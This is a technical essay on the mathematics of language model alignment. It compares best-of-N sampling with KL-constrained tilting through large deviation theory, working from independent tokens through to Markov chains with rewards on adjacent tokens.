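# How long-range dependence in text changes the trade-off between reward and divergence in language model alignment

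## Reward, divergence and the two methods compared

Language model alignment adjusts a trained model so that its responses score higher on some measure of quality, such as human approval, while staying close to what the model produced before. These aims conflict because raising the score means making some responses more likely and others less likely, and the further this goes, the less the model resembles the original. Researchers usually plot the trade-off as a curve of expected reward against Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

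Theorists have mostly compared two methods. KL-constrained reinforcement learning retrains the model to increase reward while keeping the divergence within a limit. Its ideal result is the tilted distribution, which has an exact formula. Best-of-N sampling does not change the model, but draws N responses from it and returns the one with the highest reward. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) that the two methods agree in the limit of long responses if the words in a response are independent. Words in real text are not independent, so it matters how much the agreement depends on that assumption.

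### Responses and rewards

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y of m tokens is the product of these:

Q(y) = Q(y₁) × Q(y₂ | y₁) × … × Q(y_m | y₁, …, y_{m−1})

Q is the reference model, the model before alignment, and the notation omits the prompt, which stays fixed. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. In their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write the formula so that each factor can depend on every earlier token, which puts no limit on how far back a dependence can reach. Independent tokens are the special case in which no factor depends on earlier tokens.

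The reward r(y) usually comes from a second network, the reward model. To train it, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of such choices, sets the probability that a person prefers y to y′ at 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))), and training fits the scores r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers convert a language model into a reward model, often by adding a small linear layer that turns its final hidden state into a single number. That number scores the whole response. Much of the theory instead uses an additive reward, a sum of scores for single tokens or short runs of adjacent tokens, because sums are far easier to analyse.

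### Why the divergence has a limit

For an aligned distribution q, the KL divergence from the reference model is

KL(q ‖ Q) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A divergence of one nat means that responses drawn from q are typically about e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under q as under Q (in the sense of a geometric mean). The order of the two distributions matters, since KL(Q ‖ q) is in general a different number.

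One reason to limit divergence is that a model trained only to maximize expected reward should put all its probability on the top-scoring response, or share it among several if they tie, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This would happen even with a perfect reward, and it appears in experiments as repetitive and less fluent text.

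Rewards are also imperfect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised against a second model trained on the gold model's labels. The gold score rose at first, roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, then fell with further optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the total divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further divergence brings no gain that the preference data can support.

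The remaining argument is that divergence tracks the loss of other abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tuned models on new tasks and tested them on old ones. Forgetting followed a single curve as a function of divergence, whichever training method they used; a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance in a toy image task and 71% in language models. However, they measured KL(Q ‖ q), the reverse of the divergence that alignment methods constrain. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and cases where more divergence did not bring more forgetting. KL divergence is therefore a rough measure of lost abilities, but it is the quantity for which the theory has exact answers.

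### The tilted distribution

KL-constrained reinforcement learning sets the following problem: among all distributions q over responses of m tokens, maximise the expected reward E_q[r(Y)] subject to

KL(q ‖ Q) ≤ mδ.

The number δ is the budget, in nats per token. The solution reweights every response by an exponential function of its reward:

q_β(y) = Q(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z(β), with Z(β) = Σ Q(z) exp(β r(z)).

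Z(β) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If one response scores one unit more than another, tilting multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^β. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels.

A short identity shows why this is the optimum. For any q,

E_q[r] − (1/β) KL(q ‖ Q) = (1/β) log Z(β) − (1/β) KL(q ‖ q_β).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this equation in nearly the same form. The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second subtracts a quantity that is zero when q = q_β and positive otherwise. So q_β is the unique maximizer of reward minus 1/β times the divergence. It also solves the constrained problem when β is chosen so that KL(q_β ‖ Q) = mδ, because any distribution with more reward would have a larger divergence from Q.

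The tilt strength β sets how far the distribution moves from the reference model. At β = 0 the two are identical, and as β grows without limit the distribution collapses onto the top-scoring responses. β also sets the trade-off between reward and divergence, since at the optimum, allowing one more nat of divergence raises total reward by about 1/β. Papers differ in how they define β. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses it as here, while Zeng and colleagues and many others use it for the penalty on divergence, which is the inverse of the tilt strength.

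Nobody can compute q_β directly for a real model, because Z(β) is a sum over every possible response. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Llama 3, Meta's language model, as 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model's parameters to approximate q_β.

### Best-of-N and its divergence

Best-of-N needs only samples and a reward model. The distribution of its output, π_N, has a simple form if no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from Q scores at most r(y), and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly less. The best of N draws scores at most r(y) exactly when all N of them do, so

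π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with three possible outputs, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Under best-of-4, these probabilities work out to about 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344.

For several years papers on alignment stated the divergence of best-of-N as an equality, KL(π_N ‖ Q) = log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues showed that the equality is false in general and that the right-hand side is an upper bound:

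KL(π_N ‖ Q) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N.

The formula comes from an idealised case in which rewards vary continuously. Each draw has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's output with a lower reward. Ranks under Q are then uniform, and the highest of N ranks has density N u^{N−1}. The divergence of that density from the uniform one is log N + (N−1) E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/N under this density, the divergence is exactly log N − (N−1)/N.

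The equality fails for text because text is discrete. A response with probability 0.1 occupies a whole stretch of ranks of length 0.1. Returning only the response discards where in that stretch the winning rank fell, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence (the data-processing inequality). Ties have the same effect because they merge the stretches of different responses. If every response has the same reward, best-of-N returns an ordinary draw from Q, and its divergence is zero however large N is. Mroueh extended the bound beyond finite sets of outputs and showed that equality holds when the reward has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function and identifies the response uniquely.

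The gap between the formula and the true divergence can be small or large. In the three-output example with N = 4, the true divergence is 0.445 nats and the formula gives 0.636. For a model with two equally likely outputs, Beirami and colleagues note that the true value never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000. They also proved that the gap is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the most likely response. Long open-ended responses are each so improbable that the formula is nearly exact for moderate N. For short factual answers from Google's Gemma 9B model, to prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at N ≈ 20. Any error that the formula introduces into published curves overstates the divergence of best-of-N.

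### A budget for each token

The divergence between two language models splits over tokens for the same reason that the probability of a response is a product. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the average gives the chain rule:

KL(q ‖ Q) = Σ_t E_q[ KL( q(· | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ‖ Q(· | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ) ].

Each term compares the two models' next-token distributions after the same opening, and the terms are averaged over openings written by the aligned model. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses this decomposition to estimate the divergence with less noise. It computes each next-token term exactly, whereas the usual method uses only the sampled token.

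The chain rule holds even when tokens depend on one another. If alignment shifts every next-token distribution by about the same amount, the total divergence grows in proportion to the length, which is why the theory sets the budget at mδ. A fixed total would force the change per token towards zero as responses grew longer. But δ is only an average, so most of an aligned model's divergence can come from its first few tokens and almost none from the rest.

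Best-of-N satisfies the same limit when N = exp(mδ), because the bound then gives KL(π_N ‖ Q) ≤ log N = mδ. The remaining term, (N−1)/N, is less than one nat, so after division by m it goes to zero as m grows.

This choice of N is useful for proving theorems but impractical for long responses. With δ = 0.02, a response of 100 tokens needs about 7 samples, while one of 1,000 tokens needs about 485 million. Conversely, drawing 1,000 samples of a 1,000-token response corresponds to a budget of at most 0.007 nats per token. Similarly, in the model of Aouad and colleagues, 300,000 comparisons support a useful divergence of at most about 13 nats for the whole response, whatever its length.

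### Rare averages and the price of reward

How much reward a given budget allows depends on how rare high-reward responses are under the reference model. This rarity can be calculated with large deviation theory, the branch of probability that deals with very unlikely averages. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) works out the case of independent variables that are each either 0 or 1, such as coin tosses. Suppose each token is the toss of a fair coin and the reward is the number of heads. The average reward per token, s, is then the fraction of heads.

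For long sequences the probability of a fraction near s behaves like exp(−m J(s)), with

J(s) = log 2 + s log s + (1−s) log(1−s).

The rate function J is zero at s = 1/2 and positive everywhere else, so every other fraction becomes exponentially rare as m grows and the average settles on one half, which is called reward concentration. More generally, an average satisfies a large deviation principle when its probability of lying near s falls as exp(−speed × J(s)). The speed is m for coins, but under strong dependence it can grow more slowly than m.

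For 60% heads, J(0.6) = 0.0201. The following figures are calculations from the binomial distribution.

| Tosses m | Probability of at least 60% heads | exp(−m J(0.6)) | −(1/m) log of the exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.13 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.023 |

Getting 60 heads in 100 tosses is mildly surprising, but getting 600 in 1,000 almost never happens. The exponential estimate is too high by a factor of about 5 in the first row and 13 in the second. The exponent per toss, in the last column, falls slowly towards 0.0201. A large deviation principle determines this limit but not the factors that grow more slowly than exponentially.

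This number appears in both alignment methods. Best-of-N can return a sequence with 60% heads only if one of its draws is such a sequence, which takes about 35 draws on average for 100 tosses and about 7 billion for 1,000. Tilting with β = log 1.5 ≈ 0.405 turns the fair coin into one that lands heads 60% of the time. The KL divergence of that coin from the fair one is exactly J(0.6), or about 0.0201 nats per toss. The rate function therefore gives the divergence per token needed for an average reward of s, and its slope at s is β.

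The square-root law from the experiments on reward models also appears here. Mroueh proved that when the reward under the reference model has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ², no method can raise the expected reward by more than √(2σ² KL). In 100 tosses the variance is 25 and the divergence is about 2.01 nats, so no method can add more than 10.03 heads on average, and tilting adds 10. The variance in this formula is the variance of the total reward, which changes when tokens depend on each other.

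### Memory in text

In the sentence "The keys that the porter left on the hall table last winter are still missing," the article before "hall" makes a noun likely within a word or two and then stops mattering. The plural "keys" determines the verb "are" eleven words later. The first word shows that the sentence is in English, and the language will stay the same for the rest of the page.

Autocorrelation puts a number on such links. Attach a value x_t to each token, for instance its reward, or 1 if it is a plural form and 0 if not. The autocovariance C(k) is the average of x_t x_{t+k} minus the product of the separate averages, and dividing it by the variance C(0) gives the autocorrelation at distance k. If the statistics are the same all along the sequence, the variance of a sum of m values is

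m [ C(0) + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/m) C(k) ], with k running from 1 to m−1.

For independent tokens only the first term remains, and the variance grows in proportion to m.

A sequence can have zero autocorrelation in one such value and still be dependent in other ways, so theorems often need a stronger condition. A sequence is mixing if distant parts of it become nearly independent. Formally, for any event A that concerns the tokens up to some point and any event B that concerns the tokens at least k places later, P(A and B) and P(A)P(B) differ by at most a quantity α(k) that goes to zero as k grows. How fast α(k) falls determines which limit theorems apply. In the example sentence, the influence of the article is consistent with mixing, but the choice of English is not if the model could also have answered in French, because the first word and the thousandth will then always be in the same language.

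Long-range dependence means that autocorrelations decay so slowly that their sum over all distances diverges. The usual example is a power law, C(k) proportional to k^(−γ) with γ no greater than 1. Such a sequence may still be mixing, since its distant parts eventually become independent, but too slowly for the ordinary square-root-of-m fluctuations. With γ = 1/2, going from 100 tokens to 10,000 shrinks the typical fluctuation of the average by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 for independent tokens. High averages are then less rare, which ought to change the divergence needed to reach them. Dependence may also change the shape of the curve relating divergence to reward. *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007) explains that rate functions for independent events are convex, but strong correlations can produce non-convex ones.

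### The question

Best-of-N and tilting can produce different distributions even though they share a limit on divergence. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reinforcement learning gained reward more slowly than best-of-N as divergence increased, although a trained model may not reach the ideal tilted distribution. Beirami and colleagues found that, in their three-output model, the two families of distributions can look very different while their trade-off curves are nearly the same.

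The theory therefore compares the distributions themselves, through KL(π_N ‖ q_β), and divides by m. This is a lenient standard. A total divergence that grows like √m passes it, even though it amounts to 100 nats at 10,000 tokens, where a single response could be enough to tell which method produced it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, pose the question in this form for one kind of memory, and it extends to any other. Fix a budget δ > 0, set N = exp(mδ), and choose β so that KL(q_β ‖ Q) = mδ. For which reference models Q and which rewards r does

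(1/m) KL(π_N ‖ q_β)

go to zero as m grows without limit?

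## Independent tokens

Yang and colleagues proved that, in the simplest case of independent tokens, the divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted distribution goes to zero. Only some steps of the proof require independence.

### The two assumptions

The reference model draws each token independently from the same distribution p over K symbols. A response y₁, …, y_m then has probability p(y₁) × … × p(y_m), which doesn't depend on the order of its tokens. Every symbol must have a probability above some ζ > 0, and no two symbols may have the same probability.

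The reward is the sum of a fixed score for each symbol, r(y) = r(y₁) + … + r(y_m). Yang and colleagues write the score as the logarithm of the symbol's probability under another distribution. Subtracting a suitable constant puts any set of distinct scores in this form and affects neither method.

Together, the two assumptions make the probability and reward of a response depend only on its composition, meaning the share of each symbol in it (information theorists call this the type). Aligning such a model can change how often the word "not" appears but cannot control which sentence it appears in.

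### Tilting acts on each token separately

Since the reward is a sum, exp(β r(y)) is a product over tokens, and so is Q(y). The tilted distribution therefore factorises too:

q_β(y) = p_β(y₁) × … × p_β(y_m), with p_β(k) = p(k) exp(β r(k)) / Σ_j p(j) exp(β r(j)).

The aligned model still produces independent tokens, but the probability of each symbol changes. Its divergence from Q is m KL(p_β ‖ p), so each token contributes exactly δ nats, and β does not depend on the length of the response. The ideal tilt is easy to compute in this case because the normalising sum runs over K symbols instead of all K^m responses.

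Yang and colleagues illustrate this with three symbols that have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Up to a constant, their scores are log 6 ≈ 1.79, 0 and log 2 ≈ 0.69. For a budget of δ = 0.11, a calculation gives β ≈ 0.709 and new probabilities of about 0.39, 0.16 and 0.45. The rare, high-scoring symbol almost doubles in frequency, and the average reward per token rises from 0.705 to s_δ = 1.007. (Throughout, s_δ is the average reward of the tilted distribution at budget δ.)

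As β grows, every token becomes the best symbol, and the divergence per token approaches a ceiling of log(1/0.2) = log 5 ≈ 1.61. The published theorem allows a budget δ up to log(1/ζ), but it holds only for budgets below this ceiling. Above the ceiling, the optimum is a single response made only of the best symbol. Best-of-N always has some chance of returning another response, so its divergence from that optimum is infinite.

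### How rare a high average is

Sanov's theorem gives the probability of each composition. For large m, a response from the reference model has a composition near λ with probability of about

exp(−m KL(λ ‖ p)).

The formula follows from counting sequences. About exp(m H(λ)) sequences have composition λ, where H(λ) = −Σ λ(k) log λ(k) is the entropy of λ, and each has probability exp(−m [H(λ) + KL(λ ‖ p)]). There are at most (m+1)^K compositions, which grows only as a power of m, so the most probable composition in any collection determines the exponent of the collection's total probability.

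The average reward depends only on the composition, so J(s) is the smallest value of KL(λ ‖ p) among compositions with average reward s. The tilted distribution with mean s attains this minimum, because tilting reaches a given reward at the least divergence. Hence

J(s) = KL(p_β ‖ p) = βs − Λ(β), with Λ(β) = log Σ_k p(k) exp(β r(k)),

where β is the tilt strength that makes the average equal to s. In particular, J(s_δ) = δ.

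*The concentration game* (2026) derives the same rate without counting compositions. Under the tilted distribution, responses typically have an average near s. Each response with that average is exp(−m(βs − Λ(β))) times as probable under the reference model as under the tilted one, so the total probability of such responses is smaller under the reference model by the same factor.

The tilted model has rare rewards of its own. Yang and colleagues proved a large deviation principle for them, and its rate function works out to

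J(s) − δ − β(s − s_δ),

where β now stays fixed at the value for budget δ. This is the height of the curve J above its tangent at s_δ. Touchette (2017), in *Asymptotic equivalence of probability measures and stochastic processes*, gives an equivalent formula for any quantity that satisfies a large deviation principle, so it does not require independent tokens.

### Where the best of exp(mδ) samples lands

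Among N = exp(mδ) draws, the expected number with an average reward of at least s is about

exp(m (δ − J(s))).

The exponent is negative for average rewards above s_δ, the point where J(s) = δ, so almost certainly no draw scores that high. It is positive just below s_δ, so exponentially many draws reach that level. The best draw therefore has an average reward near s_δ, which is also the average reward under the tilted distribution.

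The compositions match as well. For any composition λ with average reward s_δ,

KL(λ ‖ p) = KL(λ ‖ p_β) + δ.

The expected number of draws with composition λ is then about exp(−m KL(λ ‖ p_β)), which vanishes unless λ is close to p_β. So best-of-N returns a response whose symbol frequencies approach those of the tilted model.

For compositions that score above s_δ, the printed proof of this step wrongly treats the chance that no other draw scores higher as exponentially small. That chance actually tends to one. The mistake counts J(s) − δ twice in the exponent, but a single J(s) − δ is still positive, so the conclusion holds.

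### Equal reward forces closeness

Similar average rewards do not by themselves imply similar distributions. Yang and colleagues close this gap with a lemma. Let ψ be any distribution over responses with KL(ψ ‖ Q) ≤ mδ, and suppose its expected total reward falls short of the tilted distribution's by at most ε. Then

KL(ψ ‖ q_β) ≤ βε.

The proof starts from the identity that showed the tilted distribution to be optimal, multiplied by β and rearranged:

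KL(ψ ‖ q_β) = KL(ψ ‖ Q) − β E_ψ[r] + log Z(β).

Putting q_β in place of ψ makes the left side zero. Subtracting that equation from this one leaves

KL(ψ ‖ q_β) = [KL(ψ ‖ Q) − mδ] + β (E_{q_β}[r] − E_ψ[r]).

The bracket is at most zero and the remaining term is at most βε, which proves the lemma.

Best-of-N with N = exp(mδ) meets the budget. Its average reward per token approaches s_δ, so its shortfall in total reward, divided by m, goes to zero. Dividing the lemma by m then gives the theorem:

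(1/m) KL(π_N ‖ q_β) → 0.

The lemma holds for every reference model and every reward. Independence is used only to show that best-of-N reaches the same average reward as the tilted distribution. For a model with memory, comparing average rewards at the same budget is therefore enough, provided β stays bounded. Balasundaram and Rameshwar do this for Markov chains.

### Short responses and small vocabularies

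For finite m, best-of-N does not preserve independence. Yang and colleagues show this with the same three symbols, two-token responses and N = 2. The best symbol appears in any given position with probability 209/625, or 0.334. If the positions were independent, it would appear in both with probability 0.112, but it does so with probability 49/625, or 0.078. This happens because best-of-N selects on the total score, so a response with one high-scoring token can win without a high score from the other. The order of the tokens still carries no information, provided best-of-N breaks ties at random.

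Yang and colleagues also report that with m = 10 and N = 3, the average composition under best-of-N is "remarkably close" to the tilted one. However, the calculated frequencies of the three symbols are about 0.29, 0.21 and 0.50 under best-of-3, compared with 0.39, 0.16 and 0.45 under tilting, and best-of-3 achieves only about 56% of the tilted distribution's gain in reward. Much of the gap arises because best-of-3 has a smaller divergence, at most log 3 − 2/3 = 0.43 nats, compared with 1.1 nats for the tilted distribution.

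Another experiment in the paper used random distributions and random rewards. With more than 1,000 symbols, KL(π_N ‖ q_β) stayed below 0.01 nats for every N from 1 to 1,000, and with fewer than 10 it stayed below 0.5 nats. These divergences are unnormalized, so they show much closer agreement than the theorem guarantees.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar explain part of this for responses of a single token. Let F(l) be the probability that a draw scores at most l, and suppose that rewards vary continuously. Best-of-N multiplies the reference density by N F(l)^{N−1}, and tilting multiplies it by a constant times exp(βl). These factors agree everywhere exactly when

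F(l) = exp(β(l − b)/(N − 1)) for l ≤ b,

where b is the highest possible reward. A discrete vocabulary can only approximate this. For d equally likely symbols whose rewards follow the same logarithmic pattern, the divergence is about N/(8(N−2)d²) when d is large. With N = 10 and d = 100, that is 0.000016 nats.

Vocabulary size is therefore only part of the explanation. If each score is the logarithm of a uniform random number between 0 and 1, the scores have exactly the required exponential distribution, and the two methods agree almost perfectly in a large vocabulary. If the random numbers instead come from an exponential distribution, a calculation for a very large vocabulary and N = 1,000 gives about 0.45 nats when both methods have the same divergence from Q. So agreement at small m depends on how the rewards are distributed, and random rewards may be a favourable case.

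### Divided and undivided divergence

The abstract of the 2024 paper describes the two distributions as close in KL divergence, and its introduction calls the divergence vanishingly small. The theorem supports these descriptions only when the divergence is divided by m. The undivided divergence grows without limit, as the following calculation shows.

Under the tilted distribution, the total reward is a sum of m independent scores. Its standard deviation is σ√m, where σ² is the variance of one score under p_β. In the three-symbol example, σ is 0.67, so the total reward over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 67.

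The best-of-N total varies far less. J has slope β at s_δ, so raising a threshold near the usual maximum by one unit reduces the expected number of draws above it by a factor of e^β. In the example this factor is about 2, whatever the length. Many draws therefore exceed a threshold a few units below the usual maximum, but almost none exceed one a few units above it. The probability that the maximum is at most x units above a central value c is about exp(−exp(−βx)). This is the Gumbel distribution, which Vivo (2015) derives for maxima of exponential and Gaussian variables in *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables*. Its standard deviation is π/(β√6), or about 1.8 units in the example, and does not grow with m.

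Finding c requires a sharper estimate than Sanov's theorem. For independent scores that do not all lie on a regular grid, Bahadur and Rao's formula, which *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities* (2012) discusses, gives

P(total reward ≥ ms) ≈ exp(−m J(s)) / (βσ√(2πm)).

The expected number of draws above c equals one when

c = m s_δ − (1/β) log(βσ√(2πm)).

So best-of-N falls short of the tilted distribution by an amount that grows like log m. Vivo warns that dropping the corresponding correction for Gaussian variables gives the wrong limit, even though the correction looks negligible next to the main term.

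The exact identity behind the closeness lemma now gives the undivided divergence. Best-of-N leaves about one nat of its budget unspent, and its mean total reward is c + γ/β, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Therefore

KL(π_N ‖ q_β) ≈ ½ log m + log(βσ√(2π)) − 1 − γ.

The term ½ log m arises because one reward distribution has a fixed width while the other's width grows like √m. For scores on a grid, the constant term changes but ½ log m remains. *Divergence Scaling for Distribution Matching* (2021) points out that the grid case includes every two-valued variable, such as a coin toss.

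The following figures are calculations for the three-symbol example with δ = 0.11.

| Tokens m | Samples N | Share of the tilted gain in reward | KL(π_N ‖ q_β) in nats | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 56% | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 6.0 × 10⁴ | 91% | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 × 10⁴⁷ | 98.6% | 2.1 | 0.0021 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 × 10⁴⁷⁷ | 99.8% | 3.2 | 0.00032 |

The divergence grows very slowly with the number of samples N, and it reaches the larger values only with more samples than anyone could draw. When the total reward is Gaussian, the divergence depends only on N and is about 0.77 nats at N = 1,000. The two methods are therefore fairly close at practical sample sizes, even without dividing.

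As responses get longer, however, the two methods become easy to tell apart. At 10,000 tokens, 95% of best-of-N responses have a total reward within a range about 7 units wide. Responses from the tilted distribution fall in that range only about 4% of the time. Anyone who knows the reward function could usually tell from one response which method produced it.

The direction of the divergence matters even more. About one tilted response in six scores more than σ√m below the tilted mean. Best-of-N typically has on the order of exp(βσ√m) draws that score higher than this, so it almost never returns such a response. KL(q_β ‖ π_N), which reverses the order of the distributions, therefore grows exponentially with m, and it still grows without bound after dividing by m.

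This puts the theorem outside the usual definition of equivalence. Touchette calls two sequences of distributions asymptotically equivalent when the logarithm of their probability ratio, divided by length, goes to zero in probability under both. Under his conditions, this is the same as requiring the KL divergence divided by length to go to zero in both directions. For best-of-N and tilting, it goes to zero in only one direction.

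That one direction is still useful. For any event A,

π_N(A) ≤ (KL(π_N ‖ q_β) + log 2) / log(1/q_β(A)).

If A has exponentially small probability under the tilted distribution, the denominator grows in proportion to m. The numerator grows more slowly, so the probability of A under best-of-N also goes to zero. Therefore, any average that converges exponentially fast to a value under the tilted distribution also converges to that value under best-of-N.

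There is a close parallel in statistical physics, where the microcanonical ensemble fixes a system's energy exactly and the canonical ensemble fixes only its average. Best-of-N resembles the microcanonical ensemble because it holds the total reward within a narrow range, and the canonical ensemble is a tilted distribution. *Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles* (2014) also divides the relative entropy by system size when it defines equivalence. Touchette notes that the two ensembles generally agree when particles interact over short distances and can disagree when interactions are long-range. They can also disagree when the number of separate constraints grows with the system, a case in which Zhang and Garlaschelli found a gap proportional to system size in *Strong ensemble nonequivalence in systems with local constraints* (2021). The 2024 theorem involves only one total per response,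 not a separate choice of the best candidate for every token.

### The conjecture about rare events

A short calculation disproves a conjecture by Yang and colleagues about responses whose average reward is far from s_δ. They proposed that best-of-N satisfies a large deviation principle with the same rate function as the tilted distribution.

Take an average s above s_δ. Best-of-N exceeds s if at least one of its N draws does, and when this is unlikely its probability is close to N times the probability for one draw:

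P(best-of-N average ≥ s) ≈ exp(−m (J(s) − δ)).

The probability of overshooting decays exponentially under both methods. The rate is J(s) − δ for best-of-N and J(s) − δ − β(s − s_δ) for the tilted distribution, so the probability decays faster under best-of-N.

Below s_δ the difference is larger. Best-of-N scores below s only if all N draws do. For s between the reference average and s_δ, this has probability of about

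exp(−exp(m (δ − J(s)))),

which is doubly exponentially small. On the scale of a large deviation principle with speed m, the rate is infinite, while the tilted distribution has a finite rate there. The two rate functions have the same zero, at s_δ, and differ on both sides of it.

For Gaussian rewards, we can compare the two rates explicitly. We measure rewards relative to the reference average and write ξ = s/s_δ. Vivo's rate for an unusually large maximum is ξ² − 1 at speed log N. When N = exp(mδ), this becomes δ(ξ² − 1) per token, while the tilted distribution has rate δ(ξ − 1)². At ξ = 1.1, the rates are 0.21δ and 0.01δ, respectively.

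For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and a tilted average of 60% heads, the matching number of samples is about 560 million. The probability of at least 650 heads is about 6 in 10,000 under tilting and about 4 in 10¹³ under best-of-N. The probability of at most 550 heads is about 7 in 10,000 under tilting and roughly exp(−390,000) under best-of-N.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar have already published bounds that refute the conjecture, though they use them only to prove that the best-of-N reward converges for Markov chains and do not mention the conjecture. They bound the probability of overshooting by exp(m(δ − J)), up to factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, where J is the lowest rate beyond the chosen threshold. They also give a doubly exponential bound for undershooting. Both bounds apply to independent tokens, which are a special case of their model. No published paper appears to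 state the refutation explicitly.

Touchette's results explain how the theorem can hold while the conjecture fails. Even distributions that are equivalent in his two-sided sense share only their typical values, and factors too small to affect those values can still change the probabilities of rare events. In alignment, this matters most for unusually poor responses. A tilted model still produces them with a probability that falls exponentially in m, whereas best-of-N with exp(mδ) samples almost never returns one, provided "poor" means a low score under the reward it maximises.

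## Markov chains with rewards on adjacent tokens

In a Markov chain, the next token depends only on the current one. This is the simplest model of text with memory, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar proved that best-of-N and the tilted distribution still agree on it. The closeness lemma reduces the question to whether best-of-N reaches the same average reward as tilting. Analyzing the tilted distribution is harder, because tilting no longer acts on each token separately.

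### The chain and the reward

The reference model is a Markov chain on a finite set of states, and P_ab is the probability that state b follows state a. A state can be a single token or a run of recent tokens, so a Markov chain can represent any fixed context length. For example, if the next token depends on the previous three, each state is a run of three tokens, and each step adds a new token and drops the oldest.

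The theorem requires the chain to be irreducible, meaning it can reach every state from every other, and aperiodic, meaning the possible numbers of steps between visits to a state have no common divisor greater than one. The initial state y₀ comes from the stationary distribution π, which gives the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state. A response then consists of m further steps.

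The reward is a sum over steps, r(y) = Σ_t r(y_{t−1}, y_t). Such a reward can penalise an immediate repetition or favour a particular pair of adjacent words, but it cannot measure whether the ending of a response agrees with its opening unless the states are long enough to contain both.

A reward on adjacent tokens can make each token depend on the one before, even if the reference model samples tokens independently. Csiszar, Cover and Choi (1987), in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*, started with independent symbols and conditioned on a high average of some function of adjacent pairs. In the limit of long sequences, the opening symbols behave like a Markov chain. Of the chains that meet the condition, it is the closest to the independent source in KL divergence. For example, if we select sequences with few immediate repeats, each word becomes less likely to follow itself.

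### How tilting changes each step

Tilting multiplies the probability of a response by exp(β r(y)). Both factors are products over steps, so a step from a to b contributes one entry of the matrix

G_ab = P_ab exp(β r_ab).

Rescaling these factors to sum to one at each step gives the right distribution for independent tokens but not for a chain, where each step also affects which rewards can come later.

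Suppose the model chooses between words A and B with equal probability, and both have reward 0. A token with reward 1 always follows A, a token with reward 0 always follows B, and then the model faces the same choice again. Reweighting each next token by its own reward changes nothing, however large β is, because A and B have the same reward and the tokens after them were already certain. But tilting whole responses multiplies the odds of A over B by e^β, because choosing A adds 1 to the total reward.

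The missing factor is the value of what can follow. Let h_t(a) be the average of exp(β × reward still to come) under the reference model, when the response is in state a after t steps. No reward remains at the end, so h_m(a) = 1, and the earlier values follow by working backwards:

h_{t−1}(a) = Σ_b G_ab h_t(b).

Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the tilted distribution is a Markov chain with step probabilities

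p_t(b | a) = P_ab exp(β r_ab) h_t(b) / h_{t−1}(a).

Multiplying these probabilities along a response cancels each intermediate h and leaves the tilted probability of the whole response. The tilted chain's transition probabilities depend on t, even though the reference chain's do not.

This variation disappears far from the end. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, G has a largest eigenvalue λ > 0 with an eigenvector h whose entries are all positive. Multiplying by G many times turns any positive vector into a multiple of h. With many steps remaining, h_t is therefore proportional to h, and the step probabilities approach

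p(b | a) = P_ab exp(β r_ab) h(b) / (λ h(a)), where Gh = λh.

The normalising sum Z(β) grows by a factor of about λ with each extra token, so log λ replaces the function Λ(β) from the independent case. If tokens are independent and rewards attach to single tokens, all rows of G are the same, so h is constant and cancels.

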